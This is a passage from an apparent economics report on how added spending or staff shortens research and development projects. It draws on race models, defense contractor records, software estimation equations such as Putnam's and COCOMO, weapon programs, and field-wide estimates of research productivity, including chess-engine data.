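An error about how haste affects cost does not cancel. Suppose finishing 10% sooner would really add about 20% to the cost, because hurried engineers make mistakes that others have to fix. A manager who forgets those mistakes might say 10%, which gives an ε of about 0.5 instead of 0.33. The bias can also run the other way, because someone who chose the original schedule may be inclined to think that anything faster would have been ruinous.

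A second limit is that managers can draw on experience when they consider finishing a few months earlier, but hardly anyone has experience of running the same project with ten times the budget. Their answers about schedules near the actual one are also very weak evidence about schedules far from it. For example, a second curve could match the four-year product's cost and its η of 1 at four years, but keep that η at every speed. For a schedule 5% shorter, the product's original curve gives a cost of $10.57 million and the second gives $10.53 million, a difference too small for any manager to detect. But with ten times the annual spending, the original curve gives a completion time of 2.4 years and the second gives 1.3 years.

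The samples also consist only of successful projects. Each product innovation in Mansfield's data reached its goal, so its curve shows what it would have cost to reach that goal sooner. In a field where nobody knows whether the goal is reachable, extra money raises the chance of success in any given year, and a manager has no completed project to use for comparison.

### Spending in a race

Theorists took up that second kind of problem between 1971 and 1986. They usually assumed that a firm gets diminishing returns from spending faster, the same assumption that makes the cost-time curve slope downward. Spending produces progress over a known distance in some models and a chance of success per year in others.

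Robert Lucas studied the known distance in 1971, and Grossman and Shapiro extended his analysis. Their firm compares the gain from finishing a moment sooner with the extra spending needed to do it. The gain is a year's interest on the prize, r × W, plus the research spending that the firm no longer has to pay, c, both counted as annual rates. If progress is proportional to spending raised to the power λ, the extra cost is c/λ. Setting the two equal gives

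λ = c/(c + r × W),

where c is spending at the end of the project. This is the earlier rule for choosing a schedule in another form, with the interest on the prize as the value of a year.

In principle, an outsider could use the formula to infer the elasticity λ from a firm's budget. If a prize is worth $100 million and the interest rate is 10%, each year of waiting costs $10 million. A firm that is spending $10 million a year when it finishes the project is behaving as if λ were 0.5, and one spending $40 million a year as if λ were 0.8. This works only if the firm knows its own time-cost curve and maximizes profit, and the oil projects give reason to doubt that firms generally do.

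The firm should also spend more as it gets closer to the prize, because a dollar spent later costs less in today's money. With the same power law, spending grows by r/(1 − λ) a year. At a 10% interest rate, that is 20% a year if λ is 0.5 and 50% if λ is 0.8.

In Loury's race, by contrast, a firm makes a single payment at the start, which determines its constant hazard. Returns to this payment may increase at first but eventually diminish. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, kept this relation between spending and hazard but had every firm pay its main cost annually until one of them succeeds.

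The change alters the elasticity. Suppose the hazard rises with the square root of spending. For a lone firm in Lee and Wilde's version, doubling annual spending cuts the expected time by 29%, so ε is 0.5. In Loury's version, doubling total spending gives the same 29% cut, so η is 2 and ε, measured against average annual spending, is 0.33.

The difference in when firms pay also reverses the effect of competition on each firm's spending. In Loury's model, firms invest less when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to recover what it pays at the start. In Lee and Wilde's model, they spend more, because a firm stops paying when a rival succeeds, and with more rivals it expects that to happen sooner. In both models, the first success comes sooner when there are more firms.

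A numerical example of Lee and Wilde's model distinguishes a firm's elasticity from its field's. The prize is $400 million, the discount rate is 5%, and a firm that spends x million dollars a year has a hazard of 0.02 × √x. Each firm chooses its most profitable level of spending, given what the others do.

| Firms | Annual spending per firm, $ million | Annual spending by all firms, $ million | Expected wait for the first success, years | Wait if one firm spent the whole amount, years |
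|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 144.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Every firm in the table has an ε of 0.5 for its own work. For the field as a whole, going from one firm to ten multiplies spending by 21 and gives an ε of 0.88. The field's ε is higher because the diminishing returns inside existing firms do not carry over to new ones.

If only one of the ten firms spends 1% more, it shortens its own expected time to success by 0.5%, but shortens the expected time to the first success by any firm by only 0.05%. More spending could therefore speed up a company's own research considerably while barely changing when the invention appears.

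The 0.88 depends on the firms succeeding or failing independently. If all ten instead pursued the same idea and always got the same result, the wait would be 13.1 years, as for one firm spending $14.5 million, and the field's ε would be 0.12. The same firm-level elasticity can therefore give a field elasticity anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, depending on how much the firms duplicate one another.

Mansfield's and Teece's estimates are for single projects, so they can't be applied directly to forecasts of when a whole field will succeed. One practical difference is that a company can speed up a project by hiring experienced engineers from its competitors, while a whole field must first train more of them.

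Races also make it harder to learn the elasticity from history, because firms adjust their spending to how the race is going. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro analyzed a two-firm race in which each firm must complete two stages. The leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up. Spending is therefore highest when success is already close. A historian who noticed that breakthroughs tend to follow surges in spending could easily overestimate how much the spending sped them up.

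### The records of defense contractors

Lichtenberg had data on thousands of individual research projects, which the theorists lacked. American defense contractors can choose their own research projects and recover part of the cost through their government contracts. In 1983 they spent $3.9 billion on this research, and the Defense Department reimbursed $1.7 billion. In return, the firms had to file a report on each project with its start date, its actual or expected completion date, the professional staff time used so far, and the staff time planned for the next year.

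The 4,294 completed projects were small, typically lasting 1.4 years and employing about one full-time professional. The duration and staffing figures are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very large projects. Staff time is an imperfect measure of cost, since wages made up just under half of industrial research spending.

Lichtenberg used the records to test Grossman and Shapiro's prediction that spending rises as a project advances. For each project still under way, he divided the staff time planned for the next year by the project's annual average so far. The mean ratio was 1.30 after he dropped the 10% of projects with ratios above 4. Firms tended to plan about 14% more work than they later did, and correcting for that lowers the mean ratio to about 1.14.

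So effort rose, as the theory predicts, but it would also rise in a project that needed a few months to assemble its staff. The theory also makes the more specific prediction that spending should rise less steeply where the difficulty is more uncertain, but the ratio was the same for basic research as for development.

The ratio is also too rough to estimate λ. For a project exactly one year old and an interest rate of 10%, the theory would imply a λ of 0.62 if the ratio were 1.30, but 0.24 if it were 1.14.

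Lichtenberg used the completion dates to test the race models' assumption of a constant hazard. The chance that a project still running would be completed rose at first and then fell. For development projects, it peaked after about a year and a half.

The later fall in the hazard may only mean that the easy projects had finished and the hard ones were left. This can't explain the early rise, because if each project had a constant hazard, the average hazard among unfinished projects could not increase. The early rise suggests that most projects needed time to build up results, which supports Doraszelski's objection to memoryless models.

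Lichtenberg also estimated, within each type of research, the percentage by which total staff time rose when duration was 1% longer. It was 1.27% for basic research, 1.08% for applied research, 0.91% for development, and 0.87% for concept studies, which are early analyses of possible systems. All four estimates are positive, but on a cost-time trade-off curve they would be negative, because a longer schedule would save money.

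Reversing the sign gives η, which allows a comparison with the other studies.

| Study | Projects | Basis | η | ε = 1/(1 + η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | 29 product innovations | Managers' judgment | Above 0 where more time lowers cost | Below 1 |
| Teece | 20 plants abroad | Judgment of other schedules | Above 0 | Below 1 |
| Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida | 459 oil and gas projects | Project data | Below 0 for 88%, above 0 for 12% | Above 1 for the 88% if η is above −1, below 1 for the 12% |
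| Lichtenberg, basic research | 66 | Contractors' records | −1.27 | −3.7 |
| Lichtenberg, applied research | 1,070 | Contractors' records | −1.08 | −12.5 |
| Lichtenberg, development | 2,598 | Contractors' records | −0.91 | 11.1 |
| Lichtenberg, concept studies | 560 | Contractors' records | −0.87 | 7.7 |

The last four values of ε are absurd. According to the table, 1% more staff would shorten a development project by 11% and lengthen an applied research project by 12.5%. The formula divides by 1 + η, which is close to zero here because η is close to −1, so it produces very large values of either sign. An η of exactly −1 would mean that average staffing has no relation to duration.

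It makes more sense to ask how duration varied with staffing, which can be calculated from Lichtenberg's figures for the spread of each variable. On average, projects with 1% more staff lasted 0.18% longer in basic research and 0.05% longer in applied research, but 0.04% less long in development and 0.06% less long in concept studies. The spread printed for development durations is inconsistent with the paper's other figures, so the 0.04% uses the value those figures imply. Differences in staffing account for about 5% of the variation in duration in basic research and less than 1% in the other three types.

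If contractors had assigned staff at random, these results would imply that ε is roughly zero. Contractors surely did not, since harder projects tend both to get more people and to take longer. In development, for example, ε could be 0.5 if a project with twice the staff was also hard enough to take 38% longer at equal staffing, or 0.2 if it was hard enough to take 12% longer. Both seem plausible, and the records contain no measure of difficulty with which to choose between them.

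Errors in the dates would bias the result the other way. Average staffing is total staff time divided by duration, so a project whose recorded duration is too short will also appear to have had more staff than it really had. This would make extra staff seem to save time even if they didn't. Lichtenberg found inconsistent start dates in some of the reports, so part of the small effect in development and concept studies may come from these errors.

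## Schedule equations for software and weapon programs, from 1978

Lichtenberg's contractors reported staff time and dates but not the size of each job. Software managers could roughly measure a project's size by counting the lines of code it delivered. Lawrence Putnam, then at General Electric, used that count to relate size, effort and time. He published the result in *A General Empirical Solution to the Macro Software Sizing and Estimating Problem* (1978) and later sold estimates based on it through his firm, Quantitative Software Management (QSM).

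### Putnam's fourth power

The equation is

L = A × C^(1/3) × t^(4/3).

L is the number of source statements in the finished program, C is total effort in person-years, and t is development time in years. A is a "technology constant" that reflects the tools and working conditions. For a fixed product and fixed tools, cubing both sides gives

C × t⁴ = (L/A)³ = constant.

Finishing 1% sooner therefore takes about 4% more effort, so η is 4 and ε is 0.2. The conversion formula works even though staffing on Putnam's projects rises to a peak and then tails off. A faster project has a staffing curve of the same shape, compressed into less time, so its peak and average staff rise in the same proportion.

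In *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, Putnam applied the equation to a planned system of 98,475 statements. A two-year schedule would require 23.6 person-years of effort and an average staff of about 12. Shortening the schedule by ten weeks, to 1.81 years, would require 35.4 person-years and a staff of about 20, or two-thirds more people. Allowing 19% more time could halve the effort.

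Putnam inferred from past projects that the ratio of effort to the cube of development time has a ceiling. This system reaches the ceiling at 1.81 years, and he thought managers could not finish it any faster. If the manager multiplied the staff of 12 by ten, the trade-off alone would give 1.26 years, but the ceiling limits the reduction to 1.81 years, so ε averages only 0.04 over the tenfold increase.

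The fourth power comes from Putnam's finding that productivity, in statements per person-year, was proportional to (C/t²)^(−2/3). He called C/t² difficulty. Multiplying productivity by effort gives C × (C/t²)^(−2/3), which is C^(1/3) × t^(4/3). If the exponent were −a instead, ε would be (1 − a)/(1 + a). That is 0.33 when a is 1/2, 0.2 when a is 2/3, and 0.11 when a is 0.8, so a modest error in a changes ε a great deal.

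Putnam blamed the loss of productivity on communication. Programmers must turn broad ideas into exact instructions while only partly understanding one another, and managers in a hurry start interdependent tasks in parallel. Frederick Brooks had already observed that adding people to a late software project can make it later.

### Tests of the exponent

Putnam found the pattern in records from the Army Computer Systems Command and extended it with data from IBM. He then tested the equation on more than 400 systems whose records the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center had collected. In *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, he reported a remarkably good fit and wrote that the Rome data "proves" the equation for practical engineering purposes.

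The Rome comparison is a much weaker test of the trade-off than it appears. Putnam combined the software equation with his ceiling and compared how effort, staffing and duration grow with program size. On the ceiling, effort is proportional to t³, so size is proportional to t^(7/3). An equation with exponents of 1/2 on effort and 5/6 on time also gives 7/3, and therefore the same growth with size, so the comparison is no evidence for one equation over the other, even though the second has an η of 1.67 and an ε of 0.375.

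The technology constant also gave Putnam a lot of freedom in fitting the data. No single value fitted the Rome data, so he needed two sequences of six or seven values, from about 600 to 14,000. Because the trade-off law cubes the constant, two projects of the same size and duration could differ in effort by a factor of more than 12,000 and both still fit the law.

The productivity relation is also prone to a statistical artifact. Productivity is size divided by effort, and difficulty is effort divided by the square of time, so random variation in effort moves them in opposite directions. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code describes a simulation by Han Suelmann in which random data from a suitable distribution produce Putnam's patterns. If size, effort and duration are unrelated, and effort varies three times as much as duration on a logarithmic scale, regressing productivity on difficulty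 gives an exponent of −0.69. This converts to an ε of 0.18, almost exactly Putnam's elasticity, even though the data contain no trade-off.

Independent data gave Putnam little support. *Time-Sensitive Cost Models in the Commercial MIS Environment* (Jeffery, 1987) found that longer or shorter schedules did not consistently affect effort in business information systems. When Shape of Code replotted 44 of Jeffery's projects, effort rose with the 1.4 power of duration. Treating that as a trade-off between effort and duration would make η −1.4 and ε −2.5, the same kind of absurd value that Lichtenberg's records give.

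*Looking At Schedule Vs. Effort In Software Engineering* (Gaffney, 2008) compares four equations of Putnam's general form, including Putnam's own, for an audience of estimators. Gaffney worked at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin.

| η | Effect on effort of a 4% shorter schedule | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +16% | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | +3.5% | 0.53 |
| 0.08 | +0.3% | 0.93 |
| −0.68 | −2.7% | about 3 |

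Gaffney noted that some people would consider the 16% unrealistic. He suggested that the equations might describe different ranges of schedule, and that a single organization could experience all of those ranges. He also warned that an organization's database may contain no compressed projects. In that case, the fitted exponents come entirely from differences between uncompressed projects.

Putnam and Thayer acknowledged that people questioned the size of the trade-off, but maintained that substantial data supported something close to the fourth power. *Familiar Metric Management*, a series of articles by Putnam's firm QSM, defended the fourth power as approximately right after nearly 20 years of use, though only over a range of about 30% in development time. Good estimates in practice are not strong evidence for the exponent, because users can calibrate the technology constant to past projects.

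A later article in the series compared projects with large and small staffs. Near the middle of the size range, QSM found that large-staff projects took 8.9 months on average and small-staff projects took 9.1. QSM attributes the small difference to big teams creating more defects and losing time fixing them. If the large teams had only twice as many people, the gap implies an ε of 0.03, whereas the fourth power predicts a saving of 13%, or more than a month. So the comparison does not support the fourth power, unless the large teams were also doing harder work per line of code, which is quite likely and would not show up in a line count.

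### COCOMO's penalties for haste

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at TRW, took a different approach in his Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), published in 1981. The model estimates a normal schedule for a job, then multiplies the effort by a penalty if the customer wants the software sooner. In the original version, finishing in 85% of the normal time raised effort by 8%, and finishing in 75% raised it by 23%. Boehm advised that 75% was about the limit, however many people a manager added.

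The COCOMO II manual by the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) raised the two penalties to 14% and 43%. It also dropped a small penalty for slow schedules, treating the money a slower project saves with a smaller team as roughly equal to the added cost of longer administration.

To convert a penalty to ε, we need the change in staff. Under COCOMO II, finishing a project in 0.75 of the time takes 1.43 times the effort, so the average staff is 1.91 times as large. That gives an ε of ln(1/0.75)/ln(1.91), or 0.45.

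Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, checked the penalties against completed projects. They divided each project's actual effort by the effort COCOMO II would predict if it ignored schedule pressure. In the 161 projects used to calibrate the model's 2000 version, the median ratio was 1.94 where managers had rated the schedule as 75% of normal and 1.04 where they had rated it as normal. In a partly overlapping set of 192 projects, the medians were 1.62 and 0.98.

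| Basis | Effort at 75% of the time | Average staff at 75% of the time | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's equation | × 3.16 | × 4.21 | 0.20 |
| COCOMO, 1981 | × 1.23 | × 1.64 | 0.58 |
| COCOMO II, 2000 | × 1.43 | × 1.91 | 0.45 |
| Yang and colleagues, 161 projects | × 1.87 | × 2.49 | 0.32 |
| Yang and colleagues, 192 projects | × 1.65 | × 2.20 | 0.36 |

The penalties get steeper as the schedule shortens. Between 85% and 75% of normal time, ε is 0.49 in the 1981 version and 0.36 in the 2000 version. If 75% is the limit, even ten times the staff saves at most a quarter of the time, so ε over a tenfold increase is at most 0.12.

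The last two rows rest on little project data, because managers gave the 75% rating to only 12 of the 161 projects and 13 of the 192. The ratings also seldom agreed with the model. When Yang and colleagues compared each project's actual duration with the model's estimate of its normal duration, the result matched the manager's rating in only 26 of the 161 cases. Nineteen projects that managers had called normal finished in less than 77% of the estimated time. Those teams may have been so used to rushing that they no longer noticed, or the model may have overestimated how long the work should take. The medians could also exaggerate how much extra effort haste requires, because a manager whose project ran into trouble and used far too much effort may well remember the deadline as tight.

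Commercial estimating packages differ even for small schedule changes. As Yang and colleagues describe them, PRICE-S has no penalty within 10% of its reference schedule, which implies an ε of 1 there, while SEER-SEM treats any schedule shorter than its optimum as impossible, which implies an ε of 0. Part of this gap is only a difference in which schedule counts as normal.

### Bigger jobs take longer

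COCOMO also has an equation for the normal schedule, which is easy to mistake for a trade-off between time and effort. An earlier COCOMO II manual from the University of Southern California gives the normal duration in months as 3.0 times the person-months of effort raised to a power of about 0.33. The 2000 manual uses a multiplier of 3.67 and a power that starts at 0.28. Putnam's ceiling on effort divided by the cube of time also implies that duration grows with the cube root of effort, so a project with eight times the effort should take roughly twice as long.

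Large systems need more people and more time, so the rule cannot be used to predict what would happen if a manager added people to one of them. Interpreting the rule as the effect of effort would repeat the mistake of comparing easy programs with hard ones.

Two projects illustrate the problem. A small one employs 5 people for 12 months, using 60 person-months, and a large one employs 20 people for 24 months, using 480 person-months. The large project takes eight times as much effort and twice as long, as the cube-root rule predicts. Suppose the true ε is 0.2 for both.

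| | With 5 people | With 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Small job | 12 months (recorded) | 9.1 months (never tried) |
| Large job | 31.7 months (never tried) | 24 months (recorded) |

In either row, quadrupling the staff cuts the time by 24%. But the records contain only the 12-month and 24-month schedules, so an analyst who compares them finds that quadrupling the staff doubles the time, an apparent ε of −0.5. If ε were really 0.5, the two untried schedules would be 6 and 48 months and the records would be the same, so we can't learn anything about ε from the two recorded durations.

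The apparent elasticity is the true elasticity minus a term for difficulty. At equal staffing, the large job would take 2.64 times as long as the small one. Since the large job has four times the staff, the difficulty term is ln 2.64 / ln 4, or about 0.7. Subtracting this from the true elasticity of 0.2 gives the apparent elasticity of −0.5. Adjusting for size reduces the difficulty term but doesn't remove it, because two programs with the same number of lines can differ greatly in difficulty. Economists face the same problem when they compare research spending with progress across the whole economy.

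### Regressions on weapon programs

Weapon programs lack even a measure like lines of code, so Trozzo (1971), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, counted finished products in *Productivity of Defense RDT&E*. He related the number of new American aircraft that became operational each year to spending on aircraft development in that year and the three before. He estimated that by 1970, spending about $1.5 billion a year would produce one new aircraft annually, and spending $1.8 billion would produce two.

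So 20% more money doubles the output. Reading aircraft per year as a hazard gives a λ of 3.8, which is not credible. Spending probably peaks near completion, as in the research races, whether or not extra money affects the date. More aircraft per year can also mean that the services started more programs, each taking as long as before.

In the RAND study *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, Drezner and Smith (1990) examined individual programs. They found no strong association among the length of a program's plan, the factors that influenced the plan, and how the schedule turned out. Some programs with short plans kept to them. Drezner and Smith also found no relationship between cost growth and delay, whereas Peck and Scherer had reported a correlation of 0.57 for earlier programs.

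There can be a trade-off without a correlation, because managers who pay to recover lost time make programs more expensive but less late, which can cancel out the correlation that technical trouble creates. The length of a plan also doesn't measure effort, because a planner can promise an early date without getting more money. Drezner and Smith's results are a reason to doubt simple remedies, and they concluded that no single policy would shorten the process, but their results can't be converted into an ε.

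Regressions on funding underestimate ε when harder programs get larger budgets, as in the two-project example, while funding cuts tend to make the estimate too high. Suppose a program is already going to be 10% late for technical reasons, and Congress responds by cutting its budget by 20%. With an ε of 0.2, the cut adds another 4.6%, and the program finishes 15% late. An analyst who attributes the whole delay to the cut will estimate an ε of 0.63, about three times the true value.

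The effect of overlapping development and production is no easier to measure. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Congressional Budget Office, 1988) lists the possible benefits of a shorter program: less time incurring overheads, a more stable workforce, and less opportunity to add design changes. If these savings outweighed the cost of rework, η would be negative, as General Schriever claimed. However, the services choose which programs to overlap. If they choose urgent programs, those will also have more staff and more senior attention. If they choose technically easy ones, overlap will look safer than it would be elsewhere.

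### Budget changes imposed from outside

To estimate ε from program records, an analyst needs changes in funding that are unrelated to how hard the work is or how well it is going. A budget cut that applies equally to every program would qualify, and so would a shock that hits some programs because of their funding rules or contract timing. The analyst could then compare delays in programs that lost more money with delays in those that lost less.

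The American armed services have experienced such shocks. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a period when inflation unexpectedly reached double digits and Air Force procurement budgets fell, in real terms, below the levels of the 1950s and 1960s. The Air Force often responded by buying fewer weapons and stretching programs over more years, and the delays, added overheads and inefficient production rates raised costs. Inflation was not a reaction to trouble in any particular program, but commanders still decided which programs to stretch, and they may have chosen the ones that were already struggling. The account also concerns procurement money, which mostly pays for production, and it does not estimate how much delay each lost dollar caused. None of the software or weapon studies above uses such a shock to estimate ε.

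A small cut would not be enough to distinguish between values of ε, even if it were perfectly random. After a 10% cut, a program with five years left would take 61.3 months if ε is 0.2 and 63.2 months if it is 0.5. With prediction errors as large as those Marshall and Meckling found, telling these two values apart at the usual level of confidence would require roughly 500 programs with the cut and 500 without. With a 50% cut, the completion times would be 68.9 and 84.9 months, and about a dozen programs in each group would be enough.

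The programs would also have to keep their original goals. A service that loses half its budget will probably accept a simpler weapon or a smaller order, and the program may then finish on time for reasons unrelated to ε. An elasticity estimated from budget cuts also applies to lower levels of effort. On a cost-time curve like Peck and Scherer's, ε is higher below the original budget than above it, so the delay from halving a program's funding would overstate how much time the program could save by doubling it.

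## Returns to research effort across whole fields, 1995 to the present

Sponsors rarely double or halve the budget of a program already under way, but the effort going into whole fields of research has grown many times over. In the United States, total research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s. Economists have tried to measure how much the extra effort improved either a single technology or total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. Their data include the large increases in effort that the project studies lack, but effort and technology have mostly grown together, so it is hard to tell how much the added effort sped up the technology.

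### Duplication and difficulty

In Paul Romer's growth model of 1990, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate permanently. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction is inconsistent with the record of industrialized economies, where research had expanded enormously without faster growth. He modified the model. In the form that later studies use, the research production function is

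growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology, R is the effort rate and k is a constant. Romer's version has λ = 1 and β = 0.

Here the parallel exponent, λ, measures how adding researchers affects the pace of progress, starting from today's technology. It can fall below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work or because the additional researchers are less able than the first ones.

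The difficulty exponent, β, measures how the rate of proportional progress changes as a field's technology advances and the number of researchers stays the same. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves that rate. Duplication and rising difficulty can both make extra research look disappointing, but only duplication depends on people working at the same time. A field could avoid duplication by having fewer researchers work for longer, but progress would still get harder as the technology advanced.

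### Constant effort and growing effort

Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β shows that the quantity A^β/β rises by k × R^λ each year, whatever level the field has reached. If effort is constant, the time needed to go from level A to a target level B is therefore

T = (B^β − A^β) / (β × k × R^λ).

Effort appears only as R^λ, so 1% more effort cuts the time by λ percent. The time elasticity, ε, therefore equals λ and does not depend on β. For example, if λ is 0.5, 1% more effort cuts the time by 0.5%.

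| β | Years to double the technology level | Years with twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| 3 | 116.7 | 82.5 |

Rising difficulty makes the wait much longer, but doubling the effort shortens it by 29% in every row. This holds whether or not difficulty follows a power law, as long as difficulty depends only on the level of technology, because a team that puts in more effort then passes through the same levels in the same order, only faster.

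Most fields of interest have grown, though, and growth changes the answer. Suppose effort starts at R and grows at a rate g. After T years, A^β/β has risen by k × R^λ × (e^(λgT) − 1)/(λg). If a sponsor multiplies effort by m in every future year, the new time T′ satisfies

m^λ × (e^(λgT′) − 1) = e^(λgT) − 1.

Over a long period the two 1s hardly matter. Taking logarithms then gives λ × ln(m) + λgT′ = λgT, and λ cancels:

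T − T′ = ln(m)/g.

When effort grows 11% a year, doubling it brings the date of success forward by about 6.3 years, whether λ is 0.5 or 1. A field that doubles its staff today has the staff it would otherwise have had 6.3 years from now. It lacks only the work of the intervening years, which is a small part of the total in a fast-growing field. The next table gives the exact savings from doubling effort at this growth rate.

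| Wait without the increase, years | Years saved if λ = 0.2 | Years saved if λ = 0.5 | Years saved if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 40 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

So λ matters a lot for a goal ten years away and very little for one a century away, unless λ is close to 0. In the 40-year row, ε for the doubling is 0.14, 0.21 or 0.24. It is low even if researchers never duplicate each other's work, because the field was going to grow 81-fold by the end anyway.

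The second result holds only under two conditions. First, the larger field must keep growing at the old rate, so a sponsor who only hires the next few years' recruits early gains less. Second, progress must come only from the field's own effort. If better tools from elsewhere raise k by h percent a year, the long-run saving becomes λ × ln(m)/(λg + h), and λ no longer cancels. If the field grows by 11% a year and better tools raise k by 5% a year, doubling effort saves 4.3 years when λ is 1 and 1.9 years when λ is 0.2.

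### Falling research productivity

The best-known measurements of the equation come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They divided research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", then divided a technology's growth rate by that number and called the result research productivity.

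For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Nearly all of the fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two. In semiconductors, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. This factor depends on which firms' research spending is counted, but it is at least 8.

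Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy and 0.2 for semiconductors. Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors, but chips also improved far more, so each proportional improvement made the next one only slightly harder. β was between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. One measure of cotton research gave a β of −0.9, meaning that progress got easier. In cancer research, years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and fell sharply afterward.

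Chip density grew at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. This does not imply that ε is zero, because the researchers of 2014 were improving a far more advanced chip than those of 1971. To find ε, we would need to know how quickly the 1971 workforce could have made the later chips, and the record is compatible with almost any answer. If density grew by exactly 35% a year and effort by exactly 6.8%, every pair of exponents with β = 0.19λ fits the history perfectly.

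| λ | β that fits the history | Doublings of density by 2014 if effort had stayed at its 1971 level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 10 |

The actual number of doublings was 22. The added researchers account for none of these in the first row and more than half in the last.

Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that λ is 1. They gave four reasons. Dividing research spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, because they earn less. A different λ would change the size of the fall in research productivity but not its direction. Duplication might be serious if a field doubled in a single year but mild if it grew gradually. Economists had also not agreed on a better value. Bloom and colleagues repeated the main calculations with λ at 3/4, which lowers β for semiconductors by a quarter.

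These are good reasons for their purpose, which was to test whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, but they are weaker as evidence about ε. The wage adjustment accounts for talent but not duplication, since two well-paid researchers who make the same discovery still count as two researchers. The point about gradual growth also suggests that λ would be lower for a crash program than it has been over the field's history.

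### How 66 years become three

Statisticians can in principle estimate λ and β together. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried this in *Estimating Idea Production*, using the same research group's US data for 1948 to 2014. They added random fluctuations to Jones's equation and chose the exponents that made the observed productivity series most likely. The best fit was a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

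The usual 95% range for λ therefore runs from about −0.3 to 2.9. If a goal is 20 years away at the current level of effort, and effort rises tenfold at the start and then stays constant, the wait would be 38 years with the lowest λ in that range and about eight days with the highest.

The range is so wide because the level of technology and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. Productivity grew by about 1.4% a year on average and research effort by 5.2%. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 predicts roughly steady growth, because more researchers offset greater difficulty, but setting both exponents to 0 also predicts steady growth. To separate the exponents, an analyst needs years in which effort was unusually high or low for the technology of the time.

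The square of 0.974 is 0.949, so about 5.1% of the variation in effort is independent of the level of technology. As a rule of thumb, the same share of the sample remains useful for estimating λ or β separately, which is equivalent to about three of the 66 yearly changes in the data. Waiting for more data is impractical because cutting the standard error of λ to 0.1 would take about 4,400 years of similar records.

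The ratio λ/β is much easier to estimate. Erdil and colleagues put it at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive, which means that productivity grows about a quarter as fast as research effort in the long run. But the ratio barely constrains ε, since a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.8 gives the same ratio as a λ of 1 with a β of 4, so people who model AI laboratories have to choose λ separately.

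The data also could not rule out a λ of 0. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.13, and six of 100 fits to simulated samples produced a negative λ. Erdil and colleagues concluded that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all, and that anyone who believes it does must rely on other grounds.

Productivity gains depend on people inventing things, and the best estimate of λ is well above 0. The test result may reflect problems with the measurements more than it reflects how research works. For example, measured US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, though the country presumably hadn't lost any technical knowledge. The spending figures also include books, music and films.

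### Chess engines and other software

Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013, offers a better test. Erdil and colleagues measured its technology level by how much less computing the program needed to play at a given strength, and its effort rate by how many tests of proposed changes were completed each day on the project's shared computers. Testing rose and fell without closely following the program's progress, so the two exponents were easier to separate.

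They found a λ of 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and a β of 0.48 (standard error 0.07). With constant effort, ε would also be 0.39, and doubling the testing would shorten the time to a given level by 24%. Fixing λ at 0 gave a significantly worse fit (p = 0.004). When they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data, the remaining 20% was about 16 times as likely under the version with a free λ.

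This is the best estimate of λ for a single technology here, but the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Volunteers may run more tests when they have a promising idea, such as the neural network that greatly improved the program in 2020, which would make the estimate too high. If they test more when improvements are hard to find, the estimate would be too low. Correcting for either would require something that changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, and Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing example. Tests are also only one input, so doubling them without new ideas to test would probably achieve less than doubling the whole project.

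For each of four other kinds of software, the researchers had only one measurement of progress, the average time efficiency took to double. They measured effort by counting the authors publishing on each subject, and they started from a deliberately vague prior, a range of values considered plausible before seeing the data.

| Software | Median λ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, before any data | 1.0 | 0.08 to 12.7 |
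| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2.1 | 0.4 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.8 |

One observation cannot determine two exponents, so these ranges depend heavily on the prior. The medians above 1 are therefore poor evidence that software researchers speed one another up. The data were more informative about the ratio λ/β, which had medians between 1.1 and 3.5.

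### Estimates from patents

A larger literature estimates λ from the production of new knowledge, often by counting patents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined estimates from many such studies and found an average of around 0.2. Taken literally, that average implies that ten times the effort would yield only 1.6 times as much new knowledge a year.

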